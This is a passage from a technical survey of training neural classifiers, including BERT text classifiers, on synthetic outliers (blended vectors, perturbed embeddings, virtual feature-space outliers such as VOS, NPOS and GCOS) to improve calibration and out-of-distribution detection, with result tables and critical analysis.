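A path from a 0 to a 1 tends to run between the clusters of codes, for instance around the cluster of 3s, so the images along it combine features of several digits. If a path passes near a third class, the label includes that class. Mixup cannot add a third class to the label, and Patel and colleagues show a blend of a 5 and a 2 that looks like an 8 but is labeled with a probability of zero for 8. *RankMixup* (Noh, Park and colleagues, 2023) also objects that blended labels may misdescribe the blends, and *Beyond One-Hot Labels* (2025) argues that calibration learned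 from unrealistic pixel blends transfers poorly to real images.

Patel and colleagues also trained on the same generated images with three kinds of label, which directly tests what the label contributes. These are their results for a DenseNet, another common image network, trained on CIFAR-10, with house numbers as the unfamiliar images. They measured calibration with a variant of ECE that puts equal numbers of predictions in each bin.

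| Label on the generated images | Calibration error | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| No generated images | 3.2% | 92.8% | 0.908 |
| Small classifier's probabilities | 1.4% | 94.5% | 0.925 |
| Most probable class only | 0.6% | 93.7% | 0.891 |
| Uniform | 2.6% | 93.9% | 0.968 |

The uniform target was the best of the three for detecting house numbers and the worst for calibration. The targets ranked in the same order on both measures with a wide ResNet. When the researchers chose mostly the more ambiguous images, using the small classifier's probabilities as targets raised the AUROC to 0.974 for the DenseNet and 0.983 for the wide ResNet. However, the DenseNet's calibration error rose to 2.7%, so no label or choice of images was best on every measure.

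These results weaken the case for training on off-manifold images, because training on images close to the manifold also made the networks less confident on house numbers. But house numbers were the only unfamiliar data in the test, and training on noise with CEDA came close to the best version of OMADA on the DenseNet. For calibration alone, temperature scaling of an ordinary network mostly beat plain OMADA on CIFAR-10, while OMADA was as good or better on the harder CIFAR-100. OMADA also requires a good generative model of the data, which mixup does not.

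### Blended sentences as outliers

Sentences can't be meaningfully averaged letter by letter, so methods for text blend the vectors that represent the sentences. *DROID* (Rashwan, Zawbaa and colleagues, 2025) uses such blends as outliers for intent detection, in which a dialogue system sorts a customer's request into one of a fixed list of intents and should reject requests that fit none.

DROID passes each request through two pretrained sentence encoders and a small trainable network. To create outliers for training, it blends the resulting vectors of two requests with different intents, in a proportion drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and gives the blend a reject label. It also uses questions from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset, as real outliers, usually with 500 outliers of each kind per pass through the data. At test time, it also rejects any request whose highest intent probability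 is below a threshold. One in five blends gets at least 90% of its weight from a single request, yet has the same reject label as an even mixture.

Rashwan and colleagues tested DROID on three collections of requests, treating a quarter, half or three quarters of the intents as known. They report the F1 score, which combines the share of rejections that are correct with the share of unknown requests that the system rejects. DROID's average F1 for unknown requests was 95.9% on CLINC-150, 94.1% on BANKING77 and 93.8% on StackOverflow, higher than all twelve competitors' scores.

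The blends probably explain little of this. A competing method that DROID builds on also trains with blended vectors and unrelated questions, yet it reached only 49.7% on StackOverflow, while ADB, which uses no outliers, reached 84.3%. The encoder mattered a great deal. On BANKING77, with a quarter of the intents known and 500 outliers of each kind, replacing the encoder adapted to customer requests with a generic one lowered the F1 for known intents from 90.8% to 65.6%. Rashwan and colleagues varied the numbers of blends and unrelated questions together, so the contribution of the blends alone is unknown.

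They also state that the blends lie outside the convex hull of the known clusters, and elsewhere they describe the same samples as on-manifold. The convex hull of a set of points is the set of all their weighted averages, like the area inside a rubber band stretched around them. A blend of two points is a weighted average, so it always lies inside the hull of all the points together.

A blend can lie outside the hull of each separate cluster. If one intent occupies the interval from 0 to 1 on a line and another occupies 4 to 5, their blend at 2.5 belongs to neither but is still between 0 and 5. If a third intent occupies 2 to 3, the same blend lands in the middle of it but is labeled as a reject, which is a case of manifold intrusion. Blends can therefore fill gaps between intents, but they cannot reach a request whose vector lies beyond all of them. For such requests, DROID has to rely on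 the unrelated questions and on extrapolation.

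## Perturbed text embeddings for language models

DROID's blended vectors match no real request. Five years earlier, Kong and colleagues had trained a language model on vectors that no text produces. They shifted the vectors of a single document by a small amount, rather than averaging two documents, and called the results pseudo off-manifold samples.

Kong and colleagues used BERT, which Google released in 2018 after training it to fill in missing words in a large body of text. Fine-tuning turns BERT into a classifier by adding a new final layer and continuing training on labelled examples. On 15 of the 20 topics in 20 Newsgroups, a standard collection of news articles sorted by topic, fine-tuned BERT had an accuracy of 87.4% and an ECE of 9.5%, while an older convolutional network had an accuracy of 83.9% and an ECE of 4.0%. Kong and colleagues attribute BERT's worse calibration to its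 large capacity, which lets it overfit a few thousand labelled documents.

### Why the method perturbs vectors

Words, unlike pixels, can't be changed by small amounts. BERT's first layer looks up each word or word fragment in a table and replaces it with its embedding, a list of 768 numbers. Embeddings are continuous, so a program can calculate how the classifier's loss depends on each number and shift the numbers accordingly. The method needs no generator or outside data.

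For every document in a training batch, the program builds two artificial versions. The first is a pseudo on-manifold sample:

1. Pick another document from the batch at random.
2. Shift every number in the original document's embeddings by a random amount between −0.0001 and 0.0001.
3. Move every number by 0.0001 in the direction that brings the document's features (the output of BERT's last layer) closer to those of the other document.
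4. Clip any number that has ended up more than 0.0001 from its original value.
5. Label the result 90% with the document's own class and 10% with the class of the other document.

The pseudo off-manifold sample starts from the same document:

1. Shift every number by a random amount between −0.001 and 0.001.
2. Move every number by 0.001 in the direction that raises the classifier's loss on the correct class.
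3. Project the result onto the sphere of radius 0.001 around the original.
4. Reward the classifier for an output with high entropy.

The printed formula for the on-manifold sample minimises the cosine similarity of the two feature vectors, which would push the documents apart, although the text makes clear that the aim is to bring them together.

Distance here is $\ell_\infty$, the largest change in any single number, so the sphere is the surface of a cube. A point lies on it if at least one number has changed by exactly 0.001 and none by more. Suppose one number starts 0.0004 above its original value and another 0.0004 below, and both then increase by 0.001. The first is now 0.0014 above its original value and is clipped to 0.001 above, while the second is only 0.0006 above. On average, half of the numbers reach the limit. A document of 150 word fragments has 115,200 numbers, so some always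 do, and plain clipping already puts the sample on the sphere.

With $q$ for the classifier's output, $x'$ and $y'$ for the on-manifold sample and its label, and $x''$ for the off-manifold sample, the full objective is

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[-\log q(y|x)\bigr] + \lambda_{on}\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[\mathrm{KL}(y'\,\|\,q(\cdot|x'))\bigr] - \lambda_{off}\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[H(q(\cdot|x''))\bigr]$$

where $H$ is the entropy and both weights are 1. The program computes two extra gradients to build the samples and then trains on three versions of each document, so by a rough count fine-tuning takes about five times as much work. Kong and colleagues reject ensembles as too expensive, although an ensemble of five models would cost about the same to train. Their method does have the advantage that it adds no cost once training is over.

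### Entropy reward and uniform target

Maximising the entropy $H(q) = -\sum_k q_k \log q_k$ and minimising $\mathrm{KL}(U\,\|\,q)$ both lead to a uniform output. They differ in how strongly they push the classifier towards it. The gradients with respect to the score $z_j$ of class $j$ are

$$\frac{\partial\,\mathrm{KL}(U\|q)}{\partial z_j} = q_j - \frac{1}{K}, \qquad \frac{\partial\,(-H)}{\partial z_j} = q_j\bigl(\log q_j + H(q)\bigr)$$

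When the classifier is almost certain of one class, the logarithm of that class's probability and the entropy are both close to zero, so the gradient of the entropy reward vanishes. The gradient of the divergence approaches $1 - 1/K$. The table gives the push on the top score for ten classes, when the other nine share the remaining probability equally:

| Confidence | Divergence | Entropy reward |
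|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| 0.9 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.067 |
| 0.9999 | 0.90 | 0.001 |

The entropy reward is therefore weakest on the outputs that most need correcting. Hein and colleagues' penalty on log confidence has the same problem, with a push of only 0.01 at a confidence of 0.99. This probably matters little for Kong and colleagues, who apply the reward from the start of fine-tuning, when the new final layer still gives low-confidence predictions. It would matter more for someone repairing a classifier that is already overconfident.

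The weak push also has a benefit. In the ten-class example used earlier for the shared objective, where the correct class has a true probability of 0.99, the two terms lead to different confidences:

| Density of real data relative to samples | Best confidence, divergence | Best confidence, entropy reward |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| 1/9 | 0.19 | 0.17 |

The entropy reward reduces the classifier's justified confidence much less where real documents outnumber the samples, which is useful when the samples lie only 0.001 from real documents.

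### A score that depends on the level of confidence

Because AUROC ignores how high the confidences are, Kong and colleagues use a measure of their own, the normalised bounded area under the calibration curve (NBAUCC). The evaluator flags every input whose confidence is below a threshold, computes the F1 score of the flags, and averages it over 50 evenly spaced thresholds up to a chosen limit:

$$\mathrm{NBAUCC}_{\tau} = \frac{1}{50}\sum_{i=1}^{50} F_1\!\left(\frac{\tau\, i}{50}\right)$$

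Their main limit $\tau$ is 0.5, because a calibrated classifier should already have low confidence on inputs it gets wrong or has never learned about, so catching them should not require a high threshold. In their invented example, two classifiers both have a perfect AUROC, but the one that is confident on unfamiliar inputs has an NBAUCC of 0 and the other has 0.773.

Scores from different datasets aren't comparable. With $K$ classes, confidence can't fall below $1/K$, so thresholds below that flag nothing. This caps the score at 76 out of 100 with eight classes, while with 134 classes it can reach 100. F1 also depends on the share of unfamiliar inputs in the test set.

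More seriously, a classifier can score well on NBAUCC by having low confidence on every input. One test mixes 5,833 articles on 15 known topics with 1,699 on five held-out topics. A useless classifier that gave every topic a probability of 1/15 on every article would flag all of them as out-of-distribution at any threshold above 0.067. Its F1 would be 0.37 at 44 of the 50 thresholds, giving an NBAUCC of about 32. No method that Kong and colleagues tested scored above 10 on this mixture. NBAUCC is informative only alongside accuracy and ECE, which they do report.

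### Results on six text collections

The experiments used 20 Newsgroups, Web of Science (scientific articles in 134 fields), and Yahoo! Answers (questions in ten categories), each in two versions. One version trains on all classes and takes its unfamiliar text from an unrelated source. The other holds back some classes and uses them as the unfamiliar text, which gives near OOD inputs.

The eight baselines are plain BERT; temperature scaling; Monte Carlo dropout, which averages ten predictions made with random parts of the network switched off; label smoothing, which moves a little of each label's probability to the other classes; an entropy reward on the real documents; virtual adversarial training; mixup; and manifold mixup. Each table cell gives five-run averages for plain BERT, the best baseline and the new method, in that order.

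| Training data | ECE (%) | Unfamiliar text | NBAUCC at 0.5 (× 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 Newsgroups | 11.61 / 6.10 / 4.43 | Movie reviews | 21.65 / 47.00 / 63.92 |
| 15 of its topics | 9.24 / 4.35 / 3.69 | Other 5 topics | 2.66 / 8.78 / 9.69 |
| Web of Science | 6.74 / 3.35 / 3.04 | News stories | 49.84 / 58.48 / 71.13 |
| 100 of its fields | 6.81 / 3.63 / 3.24 | Other 34 fields | 23.12 / 28.12 / 35.60 |
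| Yahoo! Answers | 10.54 / 2.96 / 3.42 | Business reviews (Yelp) | 13.88 / 23.47 / 29.40 |
| 8 of its categories | 10.11 / 3.42 / 3.03 | Other 2 categories | 8.35 / 13.78 / 14.94 |

The new method had the lowest ECE on five of the six training sets and the best detection score on all of them. Its accuracy stayed within 0.4 points of plain BERT's. It used the same settings everywhere, while the researchers tuned each baseline separately for the lowest ECE on held-out data.

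The improvement depends heavily on the unfamiliar text. The method beat the best baseline by almost 17 points on movie reviews, but by less than one point on the five held-out newsgroup topics. An F1 score of 0.097 corresponds to catching only about one unfamiliar article in twenty. Results were similar with the threshold limit raised to 1, where the method led by 11 points on movie reviews (66.36 against 55.24) and about one on held-out topics (23.20 against 22.10).

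Kong and colleagues report that most of the differences are statistically significant at a level of 0.5, presumably a misprint for 0.05. A one-sided signed-rank test on five runs can reach 0.05 only if the method does better in all five.

The best baseline in both newsgroup detection tests was the entropy reward on real documents. None of the baselines trains on outliers, so the table doesn't show whether embedding perturbations work better than random vectors or unrelated text.

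### What each sample contributes

To separate the effects of the two types of sample, the researchers trained BERT on 20 Newsgroups with one term at a time. They also varied the radius of the on-manifold samples.

| Terms used | ECE, all topics | NBAUCC, movie reviews | ECE, 15 topics | NBAUCC, held-out topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 11.61 | 21.65 | 9.24 | 2.66 |
| Off-manifold only | 7.98 | 55.40 | 6.51 | 6.22 |
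| On-manifold only, radius 0.0001 | 6.76 | 43.87 | 4.48 | 5.33 |
| On-manifold only, radius 0.01 | 5.00 | 35.80 | 2.77 | 7.94 |
| Both | 4.43 | 63.92 | 3.69 | 9.69 |

Off-manifold samples account for most of the gain on movie reviews. On the held-out topics, however, on-manifold samples alone, with a radius of 0.01, did better than off-manifold samples alone. Kong and colleagues suggest that on-manifold samples also help detect unfamiliar text from a similar source. This matches the results with noise images and edge samples, which also helped much less with unknown classes that resemble the known ones.

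They conclude that the two terms complement each other and that removing either lowers performance. That holds for detection but not always for calibration. The on-manifold term alone reached an ECE of 2.77% on the 15 topics, lower than with both terms, and raised accuracy from 87.42% to 88.73%. The off-manifold term alone lowered accuracy to 86.48%. It also lowered ECE on ordinary articles, probably because training the classifier to be unsure close to these articles also makes it somewhat less confident on them.

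Much of the on-manifold term's benefit may come from its labels. The second document is random, so if the 20 topics are equally common, the average label gives 0.905 to the correct topic and 0.005 to each of the others. Label smoothing with a strength of 0.1 uses the same label. When the radius is tiny, the perturbed document is almost identical to the original, so the on-manifold term should behave almost like label smoothing. At a radius of 0.00001, the on-manifold term alone gave an ECE of 6.35% on all topics and 4.69% on 15 topics, close to the 6.15% and 4.35% from label smoothing. The on-manifold term did clearly better than label smoothing only at radii of 0.001 and above.

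### Does the name fit?

Kong and colleagues say that the on-manifold radius should generally be small and the off-manifold radius large, so that one sample stays on the manifold and the other leaves it. But they add that the on-manifold radius need not be the smaller one, because each term's effect also depends on its weight. In their ablation, the on-manifold radius went up to 0.01, ten times the off-manifold radius, so the "on-manifold" sample can be much further from the real document than the "off-manifold" one. The two samples reliably differ only in the direction of the step and the target.

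Virtual adversarial training makes the choice of target look even more arbitrary. It finds the small perturbation that most changes the classifier's output, then trains the classifier to keep its output unchanged under that perturbation. Kong and colleagues tried it with radii of 0.001, 0.0001 and 0.00001. At 0.001, virtual adversarial training teaches the classifier to ignore a step of that size, while off-manifold training teaches it to favor no class after such a step. Off-manifold training was much better at detecting movie reviews, scoring 63.92 against 29.62.

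Strictly speaking, neither kind of sample is on the manifold. BERT represents any text as a sequence of rows from its embedding table. These sequences are isolated points, so almost any shift, whatever its direction, leads to a point that no text can produce. An unfamiliar document still maps to one of the isolated points, so the movie reviews in the test can't resemble the off-manifold samples in the way that a static-filled image resembles noise. Training on the samples must therefore help indirectly, through the features that BERT computes from its input.

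Shifting each of the 768 numbers in a word's vector by 0.001 moves the vector by less than 0.03 in Euclidean distance. Replacing each shifted vector with the nearest row of the embedding table would almost certainly recover the original document, although Kong and colleagues don't check this. If it does, the off-manifold sample is a readable article about hockey, for example, and the classifier is trained to treat its topic as unknown.

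### Whether adversarial steps leave the manifold

To justify the term "off-manifold", Kong and colleagues cite two studies as evidence that a step that increases the loss moves away from the manifold. Both studies tested images or synthetic points, and only one supports the claim.

*Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* supports the idea that adversarial attacks move images off the data manifold. Its strongest test used computer-generated letters, for which the manifold is known exactly. The attack took up to 40 steps and could change each pixel by up to 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 1. When the researchers searched for the point on the manifold closest to each attacked image, they almost always found the original image, so the attack had moved at nearly a right angle to the manifold.

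That result is less informative about adversarial directions than it seems. For a given letter and font, an image could vary in only six ways (such as by rotating or stretching) but had 784 pixels, so a step in a random direction would also have, on average, more than 99% of its squared length off the manifold. The adversarial direction matters because it fools the classifier. The same study found adversarial examples that stay on the manifold, though these were much harder to obtain.

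In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) tested the off-manifold explanation and found a counterexample. Their two classes were the surfaces of two concentric spheres, of radius 1 and 1.3, in 500 dimensions. After training on 50 million points, a network made no mistakes on 20 million new ones. The researchers then searched for errors by moving from a starting point without leaving its sphere, so every candidate was a valid member of its class. The errors they found were on average 0.18 from the starting point, while the closest pair among 10,000 random points on the inner sphere was 1.25 apart.

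They also proved that any network with even a small error rate must have errors close by. If a classifier gets a share $\mu$ of the inner sphere wrong, the average distance from a point on it to the nearest error is at most about $\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu)/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of dimensions and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. For $\mu$ = 1% and $n$ = 500, the bound is 2.33/22.4, or about 0.10.

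The spheres are an unusual case because a sphere in 500 dimensions has 499 directions along its surface and only one leading off it, whereas digits have a few directions along the surface and hundreds leading off it. Gilmer and colleagues also restricted their search to the sphere, so they didn't measure where an unrestricted attack would go. Their study neither supports nor refutes the claim about adversarial directions.

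Later work on images is divided. In *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, most of an attack on a digit lay off the manifold, but in *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples* (2022), attacks confined to an approximate manifold succeeded more often than those that left it. *When adversarial examples are excusable* (2022) stresses that it is hard to tell whether a given point is on the manifold, and notes that defences based on the off-manifold idea have a poor record. Theoretical work has continued, and *Adversarial Vulnerability as a Consequence of On-Manifold Inseparability* (2024) cites two papers from that year that relate vulnerability to the gap between the dimension of the data and that of the input space.

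The closest test on text is by Nguyen and Luu (2022), in *Textual Manifold-based Defense Against Natural Language Adversarial Examples*. They trained a generative model on the vectors with which BERT and two similar models summarise whole texts, and treated the model's output as the manifold. They then measured how far three kinds of film review lay from it:

- Unchanged reviews from the test set were close.
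- Reviews in which they had replaced random words with synonyms were about as close as the unchanged ones.
- Reviews in which an attacker had chosen the replacements to fool the classifier were clearly further away.

Unlike the experiment on letters, this one controlled for the size of the change, and the direction mattered. Nguyen and Luu also used the finding to build a defence that moves each text's vector to a nearby point on the approximate manifold before classifying it. The defence raised BERT's accuracy on news stories under one synonym attack from 39.2% to 70.0%. The shape of the manifold also mattered. On film reviews, accuracy under another attack was 33.7% with a generative model that could produce separate clusters but 4.3% with one that produced a single connected surface.

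In their experiment, the attacker swapped real words and the researchers measured the effect on the summary vector. Kong and colleagues instead shift every input embedding by a tiny amount, and nobody seems to have measured how that changes the summary vector. The attacked reviews also kept their meaning, so a good classifier should still label them correctly. Even if adversarial text does leave the manifold, that alone doesn't make a uniform output correct.

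### Why the radius matters

The off-manifold radius was the most sensitive setting that Kong and colleagues examined. If it is too small, the classifier has to be confident about a document and completely uncertain about a point right next to it. Suppose the correct class's logit leads by 5 at the document and by 0 at the sample. The lead then has to fall by 5,000 per unit of distance with a radius of 0.001, and by 50,000 with a radius of 0.0001. A network that can't change that fast ends up less confident on the document itself. This under-confidence explains the sharp rise in ECE at small radii.

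If the radius is too large, detection gets worse because, in their words, the regularisation is too weak. They don't explain this further, but two causes are likely. A sample far from any document is easy to recognise as strange, so the network can learn to be unsure there without changing its behaviour near real text. The program also computes the direction of the step only once, close to the document, and the further it moves in that direction, the less likely the loss is to still be rising.

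A large radius is also less of a problem for a method like the worst-case noise of Hein and colleagues, which searches for points where the network is confident. The step of Kong and colleagues instead raises the loss on the correct class, which at first makes the classifier less confident. If the step ends where the output is already close to uniform, the entropy reward has almost no effect.

### Training for a lack of evidence

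As in the example of the euro coin and the poker chip, a uniform output can mean either that the evidence is balanced or that there is none. Hu and Khan (2021), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reliable Text Classification*, keep the off-manifold samples but train the network to tell these cases apart. Their network outputs an amount of evidence $e_k \ge 0$ for each class instead of a probability. Adding 1 to each gives $\alpha_k = e_k + 1$, and with $S$ for the sum of the $\alpha_k$,

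$$p_k = \frac{\alpha_k}{S}, \qquad \text{vacuity} = \frac{K}{S}$$

Vacuity is 1 when the network has no evidence at all and falls towards 0 as evidence accumulates for any class. They illustrate this with a classifier that sorts restaurant reviews into positive and negative:

| Input | $\alpha$ | Probabilities | Vacuity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A scathing review | 1, 99 | 0.01, 0.99 | 0.02 |
| Bad restaurant, acceptable food for the price | 50, 50 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.02 |
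| "Deep learning is data hungry." | 1, 1 | 0.5, 0.5 | 1 |

Training lowers vacuity on real examples and raises it on outliers, which are either Wikipedia sentences, as in outlier exposure, or off-manifold samples with a radius of 0.01. Kong and colleagues used the same radius for samples they called on-manifold.

Hu and Khan trained BERT on 20 Newsgroups, on TREC (short questions of 50 types) and on SST (film reviews labelled by sentiment), and tested each classifier on five other text collections. They ran the method of Kong and colleagues with its default settings. The table gives the average AUROC in per cent. The last three columns show results for versions of Hu and Khan's method that use different outliers.

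| Trained on | Plain BERT | Kong and colleagues | Outlier exposure | Vacuity, off-manifold | Vacuity, Wikipedia | Vacuity, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 Newsgroups | 91.8 | 95.7 | 98.6 | 95.3 | 99.1 | 99.7 |
| TREC | 63.5 | 76.8 | 95.3 | 82.7 | 99.5 | 99.4 |
| SST | 75.6 | 81.8 | 86.7 | 89.5 | 87.8 | 91.9 |

This experiment adds the comparison with real outliers that the original experiments lacked. Off-manifold samples improved on plain BERT for every training set, but Wikipedia sentences worked much better for TREC and somewhat better for 20 Newsgroups. When the training data already included Wikipedia sentences, adding off-manifold samples clearly helped only on SST.

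For the classifier trained on SST, the most striking result was on IMDB, another collection of film reviews. Plain BERT had an AUROC of 70.8% there, outlier exposure 83.5% and the method of Kong and colleagues 93.9%. Hu and Khan conclude that off-manifold samples are especially good at detecting unfamiliar text that is close to the training data. But IMDB reviews are also either positive or negative, so they belong to the classifier's two known classes. Users of a sentiment classifier would probably want these reviews classified, and a method that rejects them has detected only a change of source. On image captions and news text, which have little to do with film reviews, the method of Kong and colleagues did slightly worse than plain BERT.

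It is uncertain how much vacuity itself contributes. With off-manifold samples as the only outliers, the vacuity target did about as well as the method of Kong and colleagues on 20 Newsgroups and better on the other two training sets, but the methods also differed in the radius, the classification loss and the on-manifold term. Hu and Khan also support their choice of radius with detection results on IMDB, one of their test sets.

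Two of their negative results help show when perturbed embeddings work. They found that off-manifold samples did not significantly improve recurrent networks (GRUs and LSTMs), the standard models for text before BERT. They suggest that the embeddings of pretrained models contain richer features, which make perturbations more useful. Training on fake sentences made of randomly chosen words didn't help either. As with noise images, meaningless outliers seem to teach a network little about meaningful but unfamiliar inputs.

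### Newer language models

No published study seems to have tested these samples on a current language model, although such models have the same problem. *C-LoRA* (2025) describes large language models as becoming overconfident when fine-tuned on limited data. To counter this, it builds uncertainty into the small set of weights that fine-tuning adjusts, without using artificial inputs.

*Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* (2025) studies label smoothing, one of the eight baselines, in models fine-tuned to follow instructions. *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (2026) finds that the effect of smoothing depends on the model. On one language's questions from a translated multiple-choice exam, instruction tuning raised the ECE of Llama-3.1-8B from 0.216 to 0.439, and smoothing with a strength of 0.2 lowered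 it to 0.120. For Mistral-7B, tuned on the same data, smoothing raised the ECE from 0.074 to 0.126.

In *Fine-Tuning with Uncertainty-Aware Priors Makes Vision and Language Foundation Models More Reliable*, Rudner, Pan and colleagues (2025) propose the method most similar to the off-manifold term. Before fine-tuning, they define a probability distribution over the network's weights that favours weights that give uncertain outputs on inputs meaningfully different from the data. Fine-tuning then balances this preference against the fit to the labelled examples. They report significantly better calibration and better detection of unfamiliar classes on images and text.

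Applying the original method to a chatbot would also require a new training target. A topic classifier can spread its probability over a fixed list of answers, but a model that writes free text chooses from its whole vocabulary at every step. A uniform distribution over that vocabulary would produce random words, when the useful response to an unfamiliar question is "I don't know." The samples fit more naturally when a large language model is used as a classifier with a fixed set of labels.

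## Outliers synthesized in a network's feature space

Kong and colleagues shifted the vectors that enter a language model, so each artificial sample passed through the whole network before it affected the output. Researchers working on images later built artificial features instead and fed them directly to the last layer. Features are the vectors that the second-to-last layer produces.

Feature space has far fewer dimensions than pixel space. A 40-layer WideResNet, a common test network, reduces the 3,072 pixel values of a CIFAR-10 image to 128 features. Training also groups the features by class, so a simple formula may be enough to describe where one class, such as trucks, lies. Describing that class in pixel space takes a generative model, and Lee and colleagues' GAN was hard to tune.

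Synthesized feature vectors have no corresponding images, so nobody can check by eye whether they belong to a class. The loss on these vectors also directly adjusts only the last layer, while the earlier layers learn from real images alone.

### Virtual Outlier Synthesis

Du, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *VOS*, introduced the best-known method of this kind. They designed Virtual Outlier Synthesis for object detectors, which draw a box around each object in a photograph and classify what is inside. A detector for self-driving cars may never have trained on a moose, for example, and may confidently label one as a known object. The training program works as follows:

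1. Store the features of 1,000 recent objects from each class.
2. Fit a Gaussian distribution to each class. Every class $k$ has its own mean $\mu_k$, but all classes share one covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which records how widely the features spread in each direction.
3. Draw 10,000 random vectors from each Gaussian and keep the one with the lowest density.
4. Multiply the kept vectors by the weights of the last layer to get their class scores.
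5. Reduce each set of scores to a single number, the energy, and train the network to separate real features from outliers by their energy.

These outliers lie close to the data. The squared Mahalanobis distance $(v-\mu_k)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(v-\mu_k)$ measures how far a vector $v$ is from the class mean, with each direction scaled by its spread. With 128 Gaussian features, a typical draw has a squared distance of about 128, and the most extreme of 10,000 draws, which serves as the outlier, has about 196. After taking square roots, the outlier is only about a quarter farther from the mean than a typical member of the class. If the Gaussian is accurate, only about one real example in 10,000 lies that far out, so labeling such points as outliers rarely conflicts with the real data.

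### Energy and confidence

The energy of an input with class scores $z_1, \dots, z_K$ is

$$E = -\log\sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{z_k}$$

High scores give low energy. VOS passes the energy through a small network $\phi$ and adds the following term to the usual training loss, where $v$ is an outlier and $x$ a real object:

$$\mathbb{E}_{v}\bigl[\log\bigl(1+e^{-\phi(E(v))}\bigr)\bigr] + \mathbb{E}_{x}\bigl[\log\bigl(1+e^{\phi(E(x))}\bigr)\bigr]$$

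The term is small when $\phi$ is high for outliers and low for real objects. At test time, $1/(1+e^{\phi(E)})$ estimates the probability that an object is familiar, and the detector rejects objects below a threshold. (The simpler error-counting loss that Du and colleagues use to motivate this one has its inequalities reversed in print.)

This term does not include a uniform target, so it doesn't directly train the classifier to be less confident. The earlier digit classifier, with a score of 5 for "3", 2 for "8" and 0 for the other eight digits, has a confidence of 0.91 and an energy of −5.1. Subtracting 10 from every score raises the energy to 4.9 but leaves the confidence unchanged, because softmax depends only on the differences between scores. A network can therefore learn to give an outlier high energy and still classify it as a 3 with 91% confidence. Conversely, ten equal scores of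 5 give a uniform output but an energy of −7.3, which makes the input look more familiar than the confident 3.

Du and colleagues justify the energy score as a stand-in for the density of the data. This justification requires the class scores to define a joint density over inputs and labels. Ordinary training doesn't ensure this, because adding the same number to all of an input's class scores leaves the loss unchanged. The extra loss term adds some of the missing constraint.

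VOS and most of its successors train and test a detection score. A high AUROC for that score does not mean that the class probabilities are calibrated, or even that the classifier has become less confident on unfamiliar inputs.

### How much the virtual outliers add

Du and colleagues trained detectors on PASCAL VOC, a set of photographs with 20 labelled kinds of object, and tested them on images from the COCO collection that contained none of those kinds. They then replaced their outliers with others. The table gives AUROC in per cent.

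| Outliers in training | AUROC |
|---|---|
| None, energy of the plain detector | 83.69 |
| Images from a GAN | 83.67 |
| Mixup blends, $\alpha = 1$ | 63.99 |
| Real features plus Gaussian noise | 68.02 |
| Pure Gaussian noise as features | 85.98 |
| VOS | 88.70 |
| Real photographs (outlier exposure) | 90.18 |

VOS performed almost as well as outlier exposure without using any outside data. Using pure noise in feature space as the outliers gave nearly half of VOS's gain over the plain detector. Adding noise to real features instead hurt performance badly, probably because the resulting outliers overlapped with real objects. When Du and colleagues replaced the energy loss with a reject class, the FPR95 rose from 47.5% to 65.3%.

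For a CIFAR-10 classifier, the average FPR95 on six collections of unfamiliar images was 51.1% with softmax confidence, 33.0% with the energy score of the same network and 24.9% with VOS. About two thirds of the improvement therefore came from changing the score, which requires no outliers. VOS lowered accuracy only slightly, from 94.84% to 94.68%.

*Non-Parametric Outlier Synthesis* (Tao, Du and colleagues, 2023) dropped the Gaussian assumption. Its method, NPOS, finds the real features in each class that are farthest from their neighbours, typically measured by distance to the 300th nearest feature. It scatters random points around these features and keeps those farthest from the real data. A small network learns to separate the kept points from real features, but at test time NPOS uses softmax confidence based on the angles between features and class prototypes.

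Tao and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP, a model pretrained on images and their captions, on 100 ImageNet classes. The average FPR95 was 19.2% with VOS and 5.8% with NPOS. Part of the gain came from NPOS's classification loss, which pulls each class into a tight cluster. VOS improved to 15.1% with that loss, while the FPR95 of NPOS rose to 17.9% without it. With a CIFAR-100 classifier trained from scratch, NPOS lowered the average FPR95 from 68.2% to 40.8% but did much worse than VOS on Places365, a collection of scenes (80.4% against 30.0%).

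Distance from neighbours doesn't guarantee that a sample is an outlier. *OVOR* (2024), which presents a method for adding new classes to a classifier over time, warns that NPOS can produce samples that lie among the training examples.

### Steps along low-variance directions

*Geometrically Constrained Outlier Synthesis* (GCOS), presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, calculates where to put each outlier. Vernekar and colleagues used an autoencoder to find directions that lead off the data manifold. GCOS estimates such directions from the features themselves:

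1. Run a principal component analysis on the recent features of each class. This finds a set of perpendicular axes and the variance $\lambda_i$ along each axis $v_i$.
2. Set aside the widest axes, which together account for 90% of the variance. The class hardly varies along the remaining ones.
3. Pick one of the remaining axes $v$ and a random sign, and step a distance $\alpha$ from the class mean to $z = \mu + \alpha v$.
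4. Choose $\alpha$ so that $z$ is about as strange as the strangest few real examples.

The strangeness score is the squared Mahalanobis distance written in terms of the axes:

$$S(z) = \sum_i \frac{\bigl((z-\mu)^{\top}v_i\bigr)^2}{\lambda_i}$$

The program computes this score for held-out images of the class and finds the 95th and 99th percentiles. A binary search finds the step length at which an outlier would reach each percentile, and the program draws $\alpha$ at random between these two lengths. This is meant to avoid outliers that the network can't separate from real data, as well as outliers so easy to separate that it learns nothing from them.

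For example, suppose a class has two Gaussian features, with a variance of 100 along one axis and 1 along the other. The 95th and 99th percentiles of the score are then 5.99 and 9.21. A step of length $\alpha$ along an axis with variance $\lambda$ has a score of $\alpha^2/\lambda$, so it must be between $\sqrt{5.99\lambda}$ and $\sqrt{9.21\lambda}$ long to fall between these percentiles.

| Axis | Variance | Step at the 95th percentile | Step at the 99th percentile |
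|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 1 | 2.4 | 3.0 |
| Wide | 100 | 24 | 30 |

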